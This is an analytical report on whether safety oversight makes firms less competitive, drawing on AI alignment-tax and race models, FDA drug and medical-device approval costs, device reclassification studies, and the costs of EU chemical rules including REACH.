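# Does Safety Oversight Make Firms Less Competitive? Evidence from Medicine, Chemicals, Aviation, Finance and AI

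## What does it mean for safety to be competed away?

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) spend some of their money, computing power and time on safety. They test models for dangerous abilities, train them to refuse harmful requests, and sometimes hold a product back. Banks and the makers of drugs, chemicals and aircraft do comparable work, and governments have required much of it for decades. Safety oversight here means any testing, approval, inspection, reporting or capital rule intended to prevent harm, whether the law requires it or a firm adopts it voluntarily.

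AI developers often say that a firm cannot spend much on safety unless its rivals do too. Safety is competed away when every firm would prefer to take more care but takes less because it expects to lose business to rivals that cut corners. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) describes this as a collective action problem. If every firm cuts back on safety, their competitive positions stay much the same, but their products become riskier.

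Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publicly reasoned this way in February 2026. Its Responsible Scaling Policy had promised that the company would pause developing and deploying a model if it could not put adequate protections in place before the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) dropped that promise. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused and others did not, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

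### Four kinds of cost

AI researchers use the term "alignment tax" for the extra money, compute or time, or the lost performance, involved in building a safe AI system instead of an unsafe one. *Current work in AI alignment* (Christiano, 2020) described it as what developers give up by insisting on systems aligned with human values. *Alignment Tax*, an entry on the research forum Alignment Forum, describes a range from no tax, where a developer loses nothing by aligning the system and has no reason to deploy an unaligned one, to a maximum tax, where aligning the system destroys all of its performance.

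Between those extremes, the kind of burden safety puts on a firm matters as much as its size. Safety can require a one-time expense, add an expense to every unit sold, take time, or make the firm give up products and features.

A one-off cost, such as a crash-test programme or the research behind a training method, comes before the first sale and does not grow with sales, so it costs small firms more per unit. A test programme that costs 30 million adds 3 per unit for a firm selling ten million units, and 30 for a firm selling one million. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Jan Leike, who led safety work at OpenAI, roughly guessed that developing InstructGPT, an early model trained to follow instructions, cost 5–20% as much as developing GPT-3, the model it was built on. He thought the effort would have been similar for a model ten times larger or smaller.

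Costs per unit recur with every sale. For an AI model the unit is an answer, and Leike proposes measuring lost performance by the extra computation needed to win it back. If the safer model must always write two answers and keep the better one, the tax is 100%. If it must write four answers on a tenth of its tasks, the tax is 30%. (Leike's post gives 40%, which counts the first answer as extra.)

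A firm that delays a release loses the sales it would have made in the meantime, and perhaps its lead. OpenAI needed about nine months to take GPT-3 through alignment training, and about three for later models once it could reuse the data and code. How much a delay hurts a firm depends on whether being first is an advantage. Askell and colleagues assume at least a moderate first-mover advantage, but they concede that late entrants often do better, since they can borrow the leader's research and learn about the market before they commit.

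When a company gives up a product or feature for safety, the loss doesn't appear in its accounts. Askell and colleagues mention a self-driving car with a lower top speed and a facial recognition system that a company declines to build. Leike's example is DALL·E 2, OpenAI's image generator, which launched with cautious filters that blocked some legitimate uses. Two rivals with fewer filters, Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, spread more widely, but the products also differed in other ways, and Leike treats this as only a correlation.

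Firms pass only some of these costs on to customers. *Appendix 7.2*, a UK competition authority's paper on cost pass-through, treats only marginal cost (the cost of making one more unit) as relevant. If a firm's old price was the most profitable one, the firm gains nothing by raising it to recover money it has already paid for crash tests. RBB Economics' *Cost pass-through* (2014), a review for Britain's Office of Fair Trading, allows for exceptions.

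Some safety work even leaves a firm better off commercially. Most of OpenAI's customers preferred InstructGPT to untuned models of similar size, and human raters preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters to a GPT-3 with 175 billion. Firms don't need a rule to make them do work like that, but competition threatens safety work that brings no such benefit.

### Paying alone and paying together

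A safety cost is one-sided if one firm bears it and its rivals do not, and common if every firm in the market bears it. Whether safety is competed away depends at least as much on which kind of cost it is as on how large the cost is.

Suppose a firm sells 1,000 units at 120 each. Safety adds 3 to the cost of each unit, and the firm passes all of it on, raising its price by 2.5% to 123. The effect on sales depends on elasticity, the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises by 1%. Suppose the firm's own elasticity is 4, which is high because customers can buy nearly the same thing elsewhere. If only this firm pays for safety, it loses about 10% of its sales (4 × 2.5%), or 100 units, many of them to rivals. If every firm pays the 3 and raises its price by the same amount, customers can't avoid the increase by switching, though some buy less or nothing at all. With an elasticity of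 1 for the whole market, total sales fall by about 2.5% and market shares stay the same.

The effect on profit is just as uneven. Suppose each unit cost 90 to make before the safety measure and sold for 120, the price a profit-maximising firm facing an elasticity of 4 would choose. The firm then earned 30 a unit on 1,000 units, or 30,000 in all. If it alone pays for the measure and raises its price to cover the cost, it still earns 30 a unit but sells only 900 units, so its profit falls to 27,000. If it keeps its price at 120 and absorbs the cost, it earns 27 on each of 1,000 units, which is also 27,000. A safety measure that costs 2.5% of the price therefore cuts the firm's profit by 10% when it pays alone, but by only 2.5% when every firm pays.

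Full pass-through is an assumption, and a high one for a firm that bears the cost alone. RBB Economics finds that under perfect competition, where many sellers offer the same good, a lone firm cannot pass on any of the cost. In less extreme markets, lone firms typically pass on less than whole industries do, but there is little evidence on how much less. The elasticity matters even more. Leike thought that businesses which connect their own software to an AI model can switch supplier so easily that even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive. At an elasticity of 4, a firm that raised its price by 10% would lose roughly a third of its sales or more.

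Whether a cost is common also depends on how far the market extends. A rule that binds every American AI developer imposes a common cost among them, but puts them all at a disadvantage to a Chinese rival that doesn't bear it. Business may then shift from regulated firms to less regulated ones, which economists call leakage. A one-sided cost can also become a common one. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants a legal "speed limit" on AI systems that build their successors. According to *AI: Pacing 2.0* (Parekh, 2026), Anthropic already runs a 14-day version internally. Such a law would impose on Anthropic's rivals a cost that Anthropic now bears alone.

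### A race with one winner

The cautious firm in the price example shrinks, but in a race it may get nothing. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents a simple model of such a race.

In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c, uniformly distributed between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a level of safety s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so taking more precautions slows a team down. When µ is small, differences in safety affect who wins more than differences in capability do. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team values a rival's success as much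 as its own, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues then look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own. Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning in place of a rival is worth s × e. Lowering safety also adds ε to the risk of disaster, but only if the team wins, which happens with probability 1/n. The gain and loss balance at s = µ/(en), or at full safety if µ/(en) exceeds 1. More teams mean less safety because the gain from lowering safety stays the same while each team becomes less likely to win and cause a disaster. With µ and e both at 1, two teams each choose a safety of 0.5 and five each choose 0.2, so the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 80%.

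If all teams can see each other's capabilities, how safe the leader can be and still win depends on its lead over second place, Δ. The runner-up can overtake only by cutting its safety to more than Δ below the leader's. Once the leader has cut its own safety to Δ/e, where e is the enmity between teams, the runner-up would gain no more from winning at such low safety than from letting the leader win, so it stops trying. At full enmity (e = 1), a leader that is 0.5 ahead can therefore keep its safety at 0.5, while one that is 0.1 ahead can keep it only at 0.1. This makes close rivals dangerous, and adding teams tends to narrow the gap between first and second place.

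However, adding teams can lower the risk of disaster when each team knows only its own capability. Weak teams then take risks that strong teams don't need to take, and a weak team is less likely to come first in a larger field. With e at 0.5 and µ at 5, the model's formulas give a 3% chance of disaster for two teams and 1.3% for five.

Armstrong and colleagues' model has no customers who care about safety, no courts and no regulator, and one team wins the whole prize. Askell and colleagues note that AI development may instead be a perpetual race to stay ahead. They also ask why drug makers, who gain a lot from reaching the market early, do not race to the bottom on safety. Their most plausible answer is that regulation, liability and market pressure make a drug company pay for its own safety failures. Armstrong and colleagues also do not estimate µ or e for any real industry. Newer, calibrated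 models of AI races try to fill this gap.

### Two claims about oversight

People who argue that oversight slows firms fatally disagree about whether the disadvantage would fall on a single company or a whole country. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have suggested that no single company can slow down without regulation. Their objection is to slowing down alone, so it is compatible with rules that bind every company. David Sacks, formerly the White House "AI czar", worries about the country falling behind. In June 2026 he put the American lead over China at six to nine months and warned that overregulation could lose it, according to *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China* (Moriarty, 2026). President Trump takes a similar view. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*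 (Garekar, 2026) describes him rejecting a coordinated slowdown that leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supported. The worry has some basis on Sacks's figures, since a six-month delay that affected only American firms would use up at least two-thirds of the lead.

The opposing camp points to industries that have prospered under oversight. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) argues that clear rules spare firms the cost of uncertainty, and that well-designed environmental standards have prompted innovations worth more than the cost of complying. Abiri adds that Chinese developers also face oversight. Baidu held back its ERNIE Bot for roughly six months while regulators completed a mandatory security assessment. Abiri concedes that badly designed rules do harm, citing the burden American banking law places on small banks.

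The two camps are partly addressing different questions. A healthy drug industry is good evidence that firms can bear a cost they all share, which the heads of the AI companies do not deny, but it does little to show how a firm or country would fare if it bore that cost alone. Some of Abiri's numbers are also weaker evidence than they seem. Start-ups that completed testing in the British financial regulator's "sandbox", a supervised trial scheme, received 6.6 times as much investment as their peers, but firms good enough to enter and finish such a scheme would probably have attracted more money anyway.

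### Measuring competitiveness

Economists use several measures to tell whether a rule hurt the firms it covers. Market share, a firm's portion of total sales, reflects costs that fall on only some firms but not costs that all firms share, as the price example shows. One-off costs and delay tend to show up in entry, the number of new firms or products, rather than in market share, because a firm that never started has no sales to lose. Survival measures which firms close or leave the market, a late and drastic sign of harm. Economists usually measure productivity as total factor productivity, the output a firm gets from a given amount of labour, capital and materials. A plant that needs 3% more of everything to make the same goods is about 3% less productive by this measure, which doesn't count the injuries the plant prevented.

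A fall in any of these may have nothing to do with the rule. Difference-in-differences tries to isolate the rule's effect by comparing the change in a group subject to the rule with the change in a similar group that is not. If sales fall by 5% in the first group and by 2% in the second, the estimated effect of the rule is a fall of 3 percentage points, assuming that sales in both groups would otherwise have changed by the same percentage. This estimate can be misleading when the two groups compete. Suppose the regulated firms lose 3% of their sales because of the rule, and their lost customers move to the comparison group, whose sales rise by 3%. The estimated effect is then 6 points, twice the real loss.

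Delay adds a cost beyond what a company spends, because investors forgo other returns while they wait for the product to sell. Capitalised cost is the spending plus those forgone returns. If a company spends 100 on trials eight years before its first sale, and its investors could have earned 10% a year elsewhere, the capitalised cost is 214. At 5% it is 148. Two estimates of what the same trials cost can therefore differ by nearly half solely because they assume different rates of return.

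## What does safety approval cost makers of drugs and medical devices?

Before a company can sell a new medicine in the United States, it must convince the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the medicine is safe and that it works. This requirement, called premarket approval, applies to everyone who sells in the American market, wherever their laboratories are. A drug maker therefore can't escape it by moving abroad, and rivals can't gain a price advantage by skipping the trials. This makes approval close to a pure common cost, one that all competitors bear. It is also expensive, though how expensive depends heavily on what one counts.

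### How a drug comes to cost $879 million

Sertkaya, Beleche and colleagues (2024), in *Costs of Drug Development and Research and Development Intensity in the US*, added up the cost of developing a drug stage by stage. After laboratory and animal work, a drug goes through three phases of human trials. Phase 1 tests safety and dose on a few dozen people, Phase 2 tests for signs of an effect in a few hundred, and Phase 3 tests whether the drug works. Some companies run further studies, called Phase 4, once the drug is on sale.

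The cost of each phase is the number of trials times the patients per trial times the cost per patient. A Phase 3 trial enrols 630 patients on average, at $53,180 per patient. Companies run 2.66 such trials per drug, according to *Drug Development* (Sertkaya and Berger, 2024), the longer government report behind the study. Phase 3 therefore costs about $89 million per drug. Adding the other stages and the FDA's $2.6 million fee brings the total for a drug that succeeds at every step to $172.7 million.

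Only 8.5% of drug candidates get from the laboratory to the market, so each success has to pay for about eleven failures. To account for those failures, Sertkaya and colleagues divide the cost of each stage by the chance that a drug entering it will reach the market. The cost of laboratory work rises from $11.8 million to $139 million. The cost of Phase 3 rises only from $89 million to $154 million, because a drug that enters it has a 58% chance of success. With failures included, the total is $515.8 million per marketed drug.

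The last step is to capitalise the cost, here at 11% a year. Laboratory spending happens on average about eight and a half years before approval, so each dollar counts as roughly $2.50 by the time the drug is on sale. The final figure is $879.3 million.

| Stage | Direct spending ($m) | With failures ($m) | Capitalised ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory and animal work | 12 | 139 | 353 |
| Phases 1 to 3 | 117 | 312 | 466 |
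| FDA review | 3 | 24 | 25 |
| Studies after approval | 41 | 41 | 35 |
| Total | 173 | 516 | 879 |

The review figures look wrong. A $2.6 million fee divided by an 88% chance of approval is about $3 million, but the published percentages imply $24 million, so the later totals may be about $20 million too high. That error would be small compared with the uncertainty in the estimate, which has a 95% confidence interval of $417 million to $1.31 billion.

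Other researchers have used different methods and reached different totals. Wouters, McKee and Luyten (2020) used investor reports for 63 drugs and first reported a median of $985 million and a mean of $1.34 billion. The journal corrected the article in September 2022, so the $985 million that other papers quote is out of date. *Association of Research and Development Investments With Treatment Costs for New Drugs*, a follow-up paper, explains that the 63 drugs were the only ones for which companies had disclosed the spending.

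In *Use of Clinical Trial Characteristics to Estimate Costs of New Drug Development*, a study from the research organisation RAND, Mulcahy, Rennane and colleagues (2025) used the total research spending of 268 drug developers to estimate the cost of keeping one patient in a trial for one month (about $6,500). They then applied that figure to 38 drugs that the FDA approved in 2019. The median drug cost $150 million directly and $708 million after including failures and forgone returns. The mean was much higher than the median, at $1.31 billion, but falls to $950 million if two drugs are left out. The often-quoted estimate of $2.8 billion comes from companies' self-reported figures, which outsiders cannot check, as Mulcahy and colleagues point out.

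### The part that comes from oversight

All of these figures measure the cost of developing a drug, only part of which comes from complying with the FDA. Without a regulator, a company would still want to know whether its drug worked and at what dose, and it would want evidence to show doctors and insurers. Mulcahy and colleagues note that it is hard to separate the trials that win approval from those that support marketing claims or new uses, but the figures from Sertkaya and colleagues allow rough bounds on the cost of compliance.

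Suppose first that companies would run every trial even if they didn't have to, so that oversight adds only the FDA's review. The fee is trivial, but the review takes 16.2 months on average, during which the money already spent earns nothing. If that money could otherwise earn 11% a year, the wait adds about $113 million. The review would then account for about 13% of the capitalised cost. This slightly overstates the FDA's contribution, since the 16.2 months include the time companies take to answer its questions.

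If companies would run no human trials unless the law required them, oversight accounts for the full cost of the trials, the review and the later studies. It also accounts for the returns forgone on laboratory spending during the seven years that trials and review take. Together these come to about $700 million, or four-fifths of the total.

The true figure lies between 13% and 80%. Some testing is clearly voluntary, since companies run an average of 2.66 Phase 3 trials when the FDA normally requires two. But evidence from medical devices suggests that companies test much less when they don't have to. *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality* (Grennan and Town, 2015) compared coronary stents, the mesh tubes that hold open a narrowed artery, in the United States and the European Union between 2004 and 2013. The FDA required proof that a stent was effective, while European certifiers assessed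 only safety. Of the stents sold only in Europe, 20% had a published clinical trial, compared with 85% of those with FDA approval. Makers of weaker stents may have avoided the American market anyway, so the rule may not explain the whole gap. Still, the gap makes it unlikely that firms would do nearly all of this testing without a requirement, and I expect the drug figure to be well above 13%.

Despite this cost, large drug companies earned profits of 13.8%, compared with 7.7% at large companies in other industries, according to a comparison that Sertkaya and colleagues cite. Patents explain much of the difference, and the comparison leaves out firms that ran out of money before approval.

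### Medical devices and the firms that pay more

The FDA sorts medical devices into three classes by risk. Makers of Class III devices, such as pacemakers and stents, generally need clinical evidence. Makers of most Class II devices only have to show that their product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. Makers of simple Class I devices, such as tongue depressors, usually only have to register.

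*Estimated Cost of Developing a Therapeutic Complex Medical Device in the US* (Sertkaya, DeVries and colleagues, 2022) estimates that developing a new Class III treatment device costs $54 million in direct spending and $522 million capitalised. It attributes 85% of the capitalised cost to the laboratory stage and only 0.5% to the FDA's review. That split understates the cost of oversight, because trials and review take about eight years after the laboratory work ends. At the paper's 10.4% cost of capital, that wait accounts for roughly $250 million of the laboratory stage's $443 million. The estimates for the laboratory stage also come from only nine experts.

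People debating device rules more often cite two other figures for FDA-related costs, $24 million for a Class II device and $75 million for a Class III device. They come from a 2010 survey of 204 companies by Josh Makower and colleagues. *Navigating the challenges of initiating pediatric device trials* reports that the same survey put total development costs at $31 million and $94 million, respectively. By these figures, FDA-related costs make up more than three-quarters of the cost of developing a device.

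There are good reasons to discount the survey's $75 million figure. Most of the companies were small, they reported their own spending, and they stood to gain from lighter review. Clinical trials are the largest item, so some of what the figure counts as regulatory cost may be testing that firms would have done anyway. However, the survey also leaves out failures and the cost of capital, which would raise the figure. *Turning Neural Prosthetics Into Viable Products* reports that the FDA itself charged $365,657 to review a Class III application in 2021, or $91,414 for a small business, whose first application was free.

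Safety approval can delay some firms more than others, even when the same rules apply to all of them. Stern (2017), in *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty*, found that the first company to bring out a new kind of high-risk device spends 7.2 months, or 34%, longer in approval than the companies that follow it. That implies a wait of about 28 months for the pioneer and 21 for the followers. Stern estimates that the extra delay costs the pioneer at least 7% of the total cost of bringing the device to market. Smith School of Business reported that an earlier version of the study put the delay at 16–21% of the time a pioneer could expect to have the market to itself.

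Stern found that approval times for medical devices were largely unrelated to how novel the technology was, but fell when the FDA published objective guidelines. The first firm to seek approval seems to wait while the regulator works out what to ask, and its rivals then benefit from that work. Earlier studies of drugs had instead found an advantage for early movers.

Small firms are less likely to be first to bring out a new kind of device. Stern takes this as a sign that delay hurts them more, since a start-up with one product has to find money for wages until it can sell something. But small firms may also be less able to invent new kinds of devices, so the pattern doesn't prove that delay hurts them more. Trials do seem to cost them more, though. Mulcahy and colleagues found that the smallest fifth of drug developers spent $11,405 for each month a patient was in a trial, 81% more than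 the largest fifth.

### What happened when the FDA relaxed its rules

The best evidence on how approval affects competition comes from devices that the FDA moved to a lower class. Rogers (2025), in *Regulating the Innovators*, studied two groups of them. In decisions announced between 1988 and 2015, the FDA moved 12 types of device from Class III to Class II, including soft contact lenses, spinal fusion devices and digital mammography machines. In 1996 and 1998, it moved many simpler products, such as hospital beds and ventilator tubing, from Class II to Class I.

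Rogers excluded regulatory changes that companies had petitioned for from the main analysis, because firms may ask for a change just when they have products ready. Patents did jump in the year those changes were announced. The decisions the FDA initiated itself were hard to predict. The contact lens decision, for example, took about a decade, largely because the evidence was in companies' confidential files.

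Rogers used difference-in-differences to compare the reclassified devices with three other groups. The first was device types that the FDA never reclassified but that had looked similar over the previous five years, for instance in their number of patents. The second was devices for similar ailments, such as extended-wear contact lenses, which stayed in Class III and served as a comparison for daily-wear lenses. The third was devices that the FDA reclassified only after the study period. Rogers prefers the first group, whose trends ran close to those of the reclassified devices before the changes. Rogers also found no sign that activity had moved from similar devices to the reclassified ones.

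After device types moved from Class III to Class II, patents rose by about 140%, from eight a year for each type. Measured against the other two comparison groups, the rise was closer to 300%. The later patents also drew two to three times as many citations, so firms were not just filing more trivial ones. Submissions of new devices to the FDA rose by 315%, from about one a year to four. Part of that jump probably came from companies bringing over devices they already sold in Europe. Patents rose more gradually, which looks more like the result of new research.

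Entry by new firms rose by 600% from a low base, going from about one newcomer per device type every fourteen years to one every two years. Established device makers also moved into the reclassified types. Firms with the least experience of FDA procedures increased their submissions by about 850%, compared with 50% for the most experienced. Strict approval had therefore protected incumbents from newcomers for these devices, even though both faced the same rule.

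Moving devices from Class II to Class I had a smaller effect on patenting. Patents rose by about 63%, but in the preferred comparison that rise could be due to chance. The number of new firms filing patents rose by 72%, with stronger statistical support. Prices of medical procedures that used the devices fell by about 27%. Rogers reports a 32% fall, but that figure treats a drop of 0.32 on a logarithmic scale as a percentage. When Rogers used human coders instead of a language model to match devices to procedures, the estimated fall was only about 13%. Prices did not change noticeably after moves from Class III to Class II.

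Matthew Fiedler, a health economist at the Brookings Institution, questioned how widely these results apply. In *Comments on “Regulating the Innovators”*, a set of slides on an earlier version of the paper, he argued that the devices leaving Class III had very different profiles from those that stayed. The FDA chose them because it thought lighter rules would be enough. Rogers accepts that the estimates apply to lower-risk devices within each class, so they are a poor guide to what would happen if the FDA stopped requiring trials of a new heart valve.

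### Did more people get hurt?

After device types moved out of Class III, reported hospitalisations rose by about three a year for each type, from a base of one every four years. The rise was statistically significant in the preferred comparison. The other two comparisons showed rises of almost the same size, but with less certainty. These results are less reassuring than Rogers's conclusion that serious injuries did not increase.

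More devices were on the market by then, so more patients were probably using them, and injuries could have risen without any single device becoming more dangerous. Rogers could link only three of the 12 device types to records of medical procedures, too few to adjust for use, so it is unclear whether the risk per patient rose.

Rogers found the reverse for devices moved from Class II to Class I, with hospitalisations falling by 61–71% relative to what would otherwise have happened. Fiedler spotted a problem with the data. The FDA's injury database began to include manufacturers' reports in 1996, the year of the first large round of reclassification. The current version of Rogers's paper estimates a fall of 1.77 hospitalisations a year for devices that had averaged only 0.14 before the change, which is possible only because reports about the comparison devices rose sharply.

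Rogers has since answered part of this objection. Reports from sources other than manufacturers, which the 1996 change did not affect, also fell. Recalls of the reclassified devices eventually dropped to about half the comparison group's level. These findings make a real improvement more believable, but its size is still doubtful.

Rogers argues that devices became safer after the FDA reduced its oversight because their makers became more exposed to liability, the duty to pay for harm that a product causes. In the early 1990s, FDA clearance gave the maker of a Class II device a defence against many injury lawsuits. The maker of a Class I device had no such protection, so it had more to lose from a dangerous product. If this is right, firms with plenty of assets should have improved most, because a small firm can go bankrupt instead of paying, and Rogers found that they did. In 2015 the FDA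 moved more than 200 further device types from Class II to Class I. Most of their makers were already open to lawsuits by then, and injuries did not change.

In 1996 the Supreme Court weakened the defence for Class II devices in general, so makers whose devices stayed in Class II lost much of their protection at about the same time. The liability explanation depends on a contrast that this ruling made less clear.

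The effect of reclassification on safety also depends on how long a type of device has existed. Rogers estimates that the effect turned from harmful to helpful at about 30 years for moves out of Class III and 63 years for moves out of Class II. A trial before sale may reveal unknown ways that a new device can fail. After decades of use, engineers can write the known failures into technical standards. Rogers concludes that standards and liability can replace approval for mature products, provided that the makers can pay damages, and suggests compulsory insurance for small firms that can't.

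The principle is more convincing than the thresholds. For moves out of Class II, the link with age was not statistically significant when injuries were measured differently. More than 80% of today's Class III device types are over 30 years old, but the FDA could have reclassified them and has not, perhaps for good reason.

### Does approval shrink a market or create one?

In 1962 Congress began to require proof that a new drug was effective as well as safe. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that the law had cut innovation. As Grennan and Town summarise the argument, testing gives buyers better information but delays products, makes entry more expensive and leaves fewer products to choose from. A company will develop a drug only if it expects sales to cover the cost, so when the cost rises, it drops the drugs with the smallest expected sales. Patients who would have benefited from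 those drugs never find out what they missed, so this harm attracts much less attention than an injury from a bad drug.

The effect of the 1962 law is hard to isolate because it applied to every new drug in the country, leaving no unaffected group of American drugs for comparison. A fall in new medicines after 1962 could have had other causes.

Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist, and colleagues replied in 2010 that approval can also create demand. A doctor can't tell a good drug from a useless one by looking at it. If both are on sale, a cautious doctor will avoid new drugs, and the maker of the good one will lose sales. Approval gives the doctor a reason to trust new products. If the extra sales are large enough, requiring approval attracts firms into the market instead of keeping them out.

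The European stent market offers a partial test of Carpenter's mechanism, because doctors there could already use stents that were still in American trials. Grennan and Town found that European use of these stents rose and became steadier as the trials went on. Use of stents that were not in American trials showed neither change. Doctors seemed to learn almost nothing from using stents in ordinary practice, because nobody systematically linked each stent to the patient's outcome. This supports Carpenter's mechanism, although sales responded to the evidence from the trials, before FDA approval.

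Because the United States required more testing than Europe, American patients had less choice of stents and later access to them. Doctors in the United States could choose from 11 stents on average, compared with 39 in Europe, and stents that reached both markets arrived in Europe ten months earlier. Grennan and Town built a model to weigh the benefits of testing against the reduced choice and delay. They estimated that Europe could raise the total benefit to patients and firms by 5–8% by requiring more testing, and that American requirements were statistically indistinguishable from the best possible policy. This result covers one product over one decade and depends on the model.

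Rogers's findings point towards Peltzman's view. If approval had been creating more business than it cost, firms should have left the market when the FDA relaxed it, but many entered. However, doctors had known many of those devices for decades and needed the FDA's reassurance less. Stents were still changing quickly, and their quality varied a lot. The costs Peltzman describes probably outweigh the benefits Carpenter describes when products are familiar, while the reverse is probably true for new ones. That would also explain why firms could profit from looser rules on contact lenses while stent makers gained sales from trials that European law did not require.

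## What do safety and pollution rules cost chemical makers and other manufacturers?

Drug approval applies to the product, wherever a company makes it. Chemical makers face both product rules and rules for their factories, such as limits on emissions and on workers' exposure to dangerous substances. A rival making the same chemical in another country must meet the product rules to sell in the same market, but it may avoid the factory rules. Chemicals are therefore a better test than medicines of what happens when only some firms bear a cost.

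### The bill for seven groups of laws

The broadest tally is *Cumulative Cost Assessment for the EU Chemical Industry* (Maroulis, de Kettenis and colleagues, 2016), which estimates the direct costs of EU laws to chemical companies between 2004 and 2014. It covers 70 laws, according to *Chemicals industry*, a European Commission summary in the REFIT Scoreboard. Maroulis and colleagues sorted the laws into seven groups by purpose. One group, chemicals legislation, includes REACH, the main EU law on testing and registering chemicals, along with laws on pesticides and hazard labels.

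The researchers collected detailed costs from 31 companies they considered typical, neither especially good nor bad at complying. Industry experts checked the figures at two workshops, and an online survey of 90 companies gave similar results. For each branch of the industry, the researchers then multiplied the cost per euro of sales by total sales.

The estimated cost of compliance was about €9.5 billion a year, or 2% of turnover (total sales). That equals 12% of value added, which is turnover minus what firms pay others for materials and services, and as much as 30% of gross operating surplus, a rough measure of profit. On these figures, a company with €100 of sales has about €17 of value added and €7 of surplus, and spends €2 on compliance. The share of turnover is the best guide to how far prices would have to rise to cover the cost, while the share of surplus shows how much is at stake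 for a firm that can't raise its prices.

| Group of laws | Share of the cost | Share of value added | Share of turnover (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emissions and industrial processes | 33% | 4% | 0.7% |
| Chemicals | 29% | 3.5% | 0.6% |
| Workers' safety | 24% | 2.9% | 0.5% |
| Energy | 9% | 1.1% | 0.2% |
| Transport | 3% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Specific products | 1% | 0.2% | under 0.1% |
| Customs and trade | 0.4% | 0.05% | under 0.1% |

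Rules on chemicals and workers' safety, which are closest to what people usually mean by safety oversight, cost about 1.1% of turnover, or €5 billion a year. Emissions and energy rules cost about 0.8%. The two groups are not fully separate, because the rules on industrial processes probably include the EU's Seveso directive, which aims to prevent major accidents.

Maroulis and colleagues claim only to have estimated the order of magnitude of the costs. Companies reported their own costs, partly from memory, and had a reason to overstate them. The researchers also assumed that every company complies fully, which overstates the total. But the study leaves out the higher prices that regulated suppliers charge, the sales that companies lose when a substance leaves the market, and most national laws. The European Commission's *Extended Impact Assessment* (2003) supports the study's largest item,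 emissions rules, which came to 4% of value added. It put environmental spending by chemical, rubber and plastics firms at 3.5%.

The burden varies a lot between branches of the industry. Regulation cost plastics makers 2.7% of their value added and pesticide makers 23.2%. Pesticides, like drugs, need approval before sale, and chemicals legislation alone cost pesticide makers about 13% of their value added.

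Rules on emissions, workers' safety and energy account for roughly two-thirds of the total, or about 1.3% of turnover. Which of these rules a firm faces depends mainly on where its factory is. If a European firm passed all of these costs on to customers and its foreign rivals had none, it would lose about 5% of its sales, assuming the elasticity of 4 used in the earlier price example. The real disadvantage is smaller because other countries also regulate their factories.

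### What people expected REACH to cost

Before REACH, European authorities knew little about most chemicals on the market. Strict testing applied only to substances first sold after 1981, and authorities had to prove that older ones posed a risk. REACH, which took effect in 2007, moved the burden of proof to industry. A company that makes or imports more than a tonne of a substance each year must register it, with evidence on its hazards and safe use, or stop selling it. The registration deadlines for existing substances were in 2010, 2013 and 2018.

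Forecasts of what REACH would cost varied widely. ChemSec's *Industry predicted the costs of REACH* (2019), an article by a group that campaigns against hazardous chemicals, lists several. The consultancy Arthur D. Little, working for the German industry federation BDI, warned that in the worst case Germany would lose 2.35 million jobs and more than 20% of its production. Cefic, the European chemical industry's association, at first expected REACH to cost industry €20–30 billion. In 2003 the Commission estimated direct costs of €2.3 billion over 11 years, or 0.04% of the industry's sales.

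Arthur D. Little's forecast was so high because it assumed that losses would spread along the supply chain. Suppose a company sells a few tonnes of a dye each year and stops making it because the tests would cost more than the dye earns. A textile firm that relied on the dye then has to change its process or accept a worse product, and its own customers may suffer. If this happens with thousands of substances, the damage far exceeds the cost of the tests.

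The European Commission considered the opposing argument that a customer who badly needs the dye can pay more for it, or pay for the tests, so the loss to customers should rarely exceed the cost of testing. The Commission accepted that this would sometimes fail, because chemical supply chains are long and companies keep their formulas secret. A manufacturer may therefore drop a substance without knowing how much someone further down the chain depends on it. But the Commission expected few such cases.

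### What REACH did cost

The European Commission's ten-year review, reprinted as EUbusiness' *Ten years of REACH* (2018), put the main direct costs of the first two registration deadlines at €2.3–2.6 billion, including the cost of passing safety information along the supply chain. The Commission's earlier *Monitoring the Impacts of REACH on Innovation, Competitiveness and SMEs* (2015) predicted that registrations for the last deadline, in 2018, would cost up to another €1.4 billion, which would bring the total to as much as €4 billion. ChemSec gives a lower figure of €3 billion for all registrations, or 0.048% of the industry's sales over the same period.

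REACH registration therefore seems to have cost 30–70% more than the Commission estimated in 2003. Part of the gap arises because the Commission discounted future spending, while the later figures apparently add up spending without discounting. The Commission had also warned that the cost could rise by €0.9 billion if regulators were slow to accept computer predictions in place of laboratory tests. Cefic's forecast was at least five times the recorded cost, but it covered all the costs of REACH, while the recorded figures mostly cover registration.

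The Arthur D. Little study assessed earlier versions of the law. After a public consultation in 2003, the Commission exempted polymers from registration, required far fewer safety reports and reduced testing for substances made in quantities of 1–10 tonnes. Those changes removed some of the costs that industry had warned about. Nobody knows how accurate its forecasts would have been for the original proposal, so it would be hasty to conclude that industry invented its numbers. Even so, a cost of this size was unlikely to eliminate 2.35 million jobs unless the knock-on effects were severe.

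An online survey for the European Commission found some sign of the chain reaction. About 30% of the companies surveyed had experienced the withdrawal of a substance, and they most often responded by switching suppliers or changing their formulas, much as the Commission had expected. ChemSec adds that Europe's leading chemical companies raised their revenues by about 10% and their profits by 27% in 2017, but concedes that this may have nothing to do with REACH.

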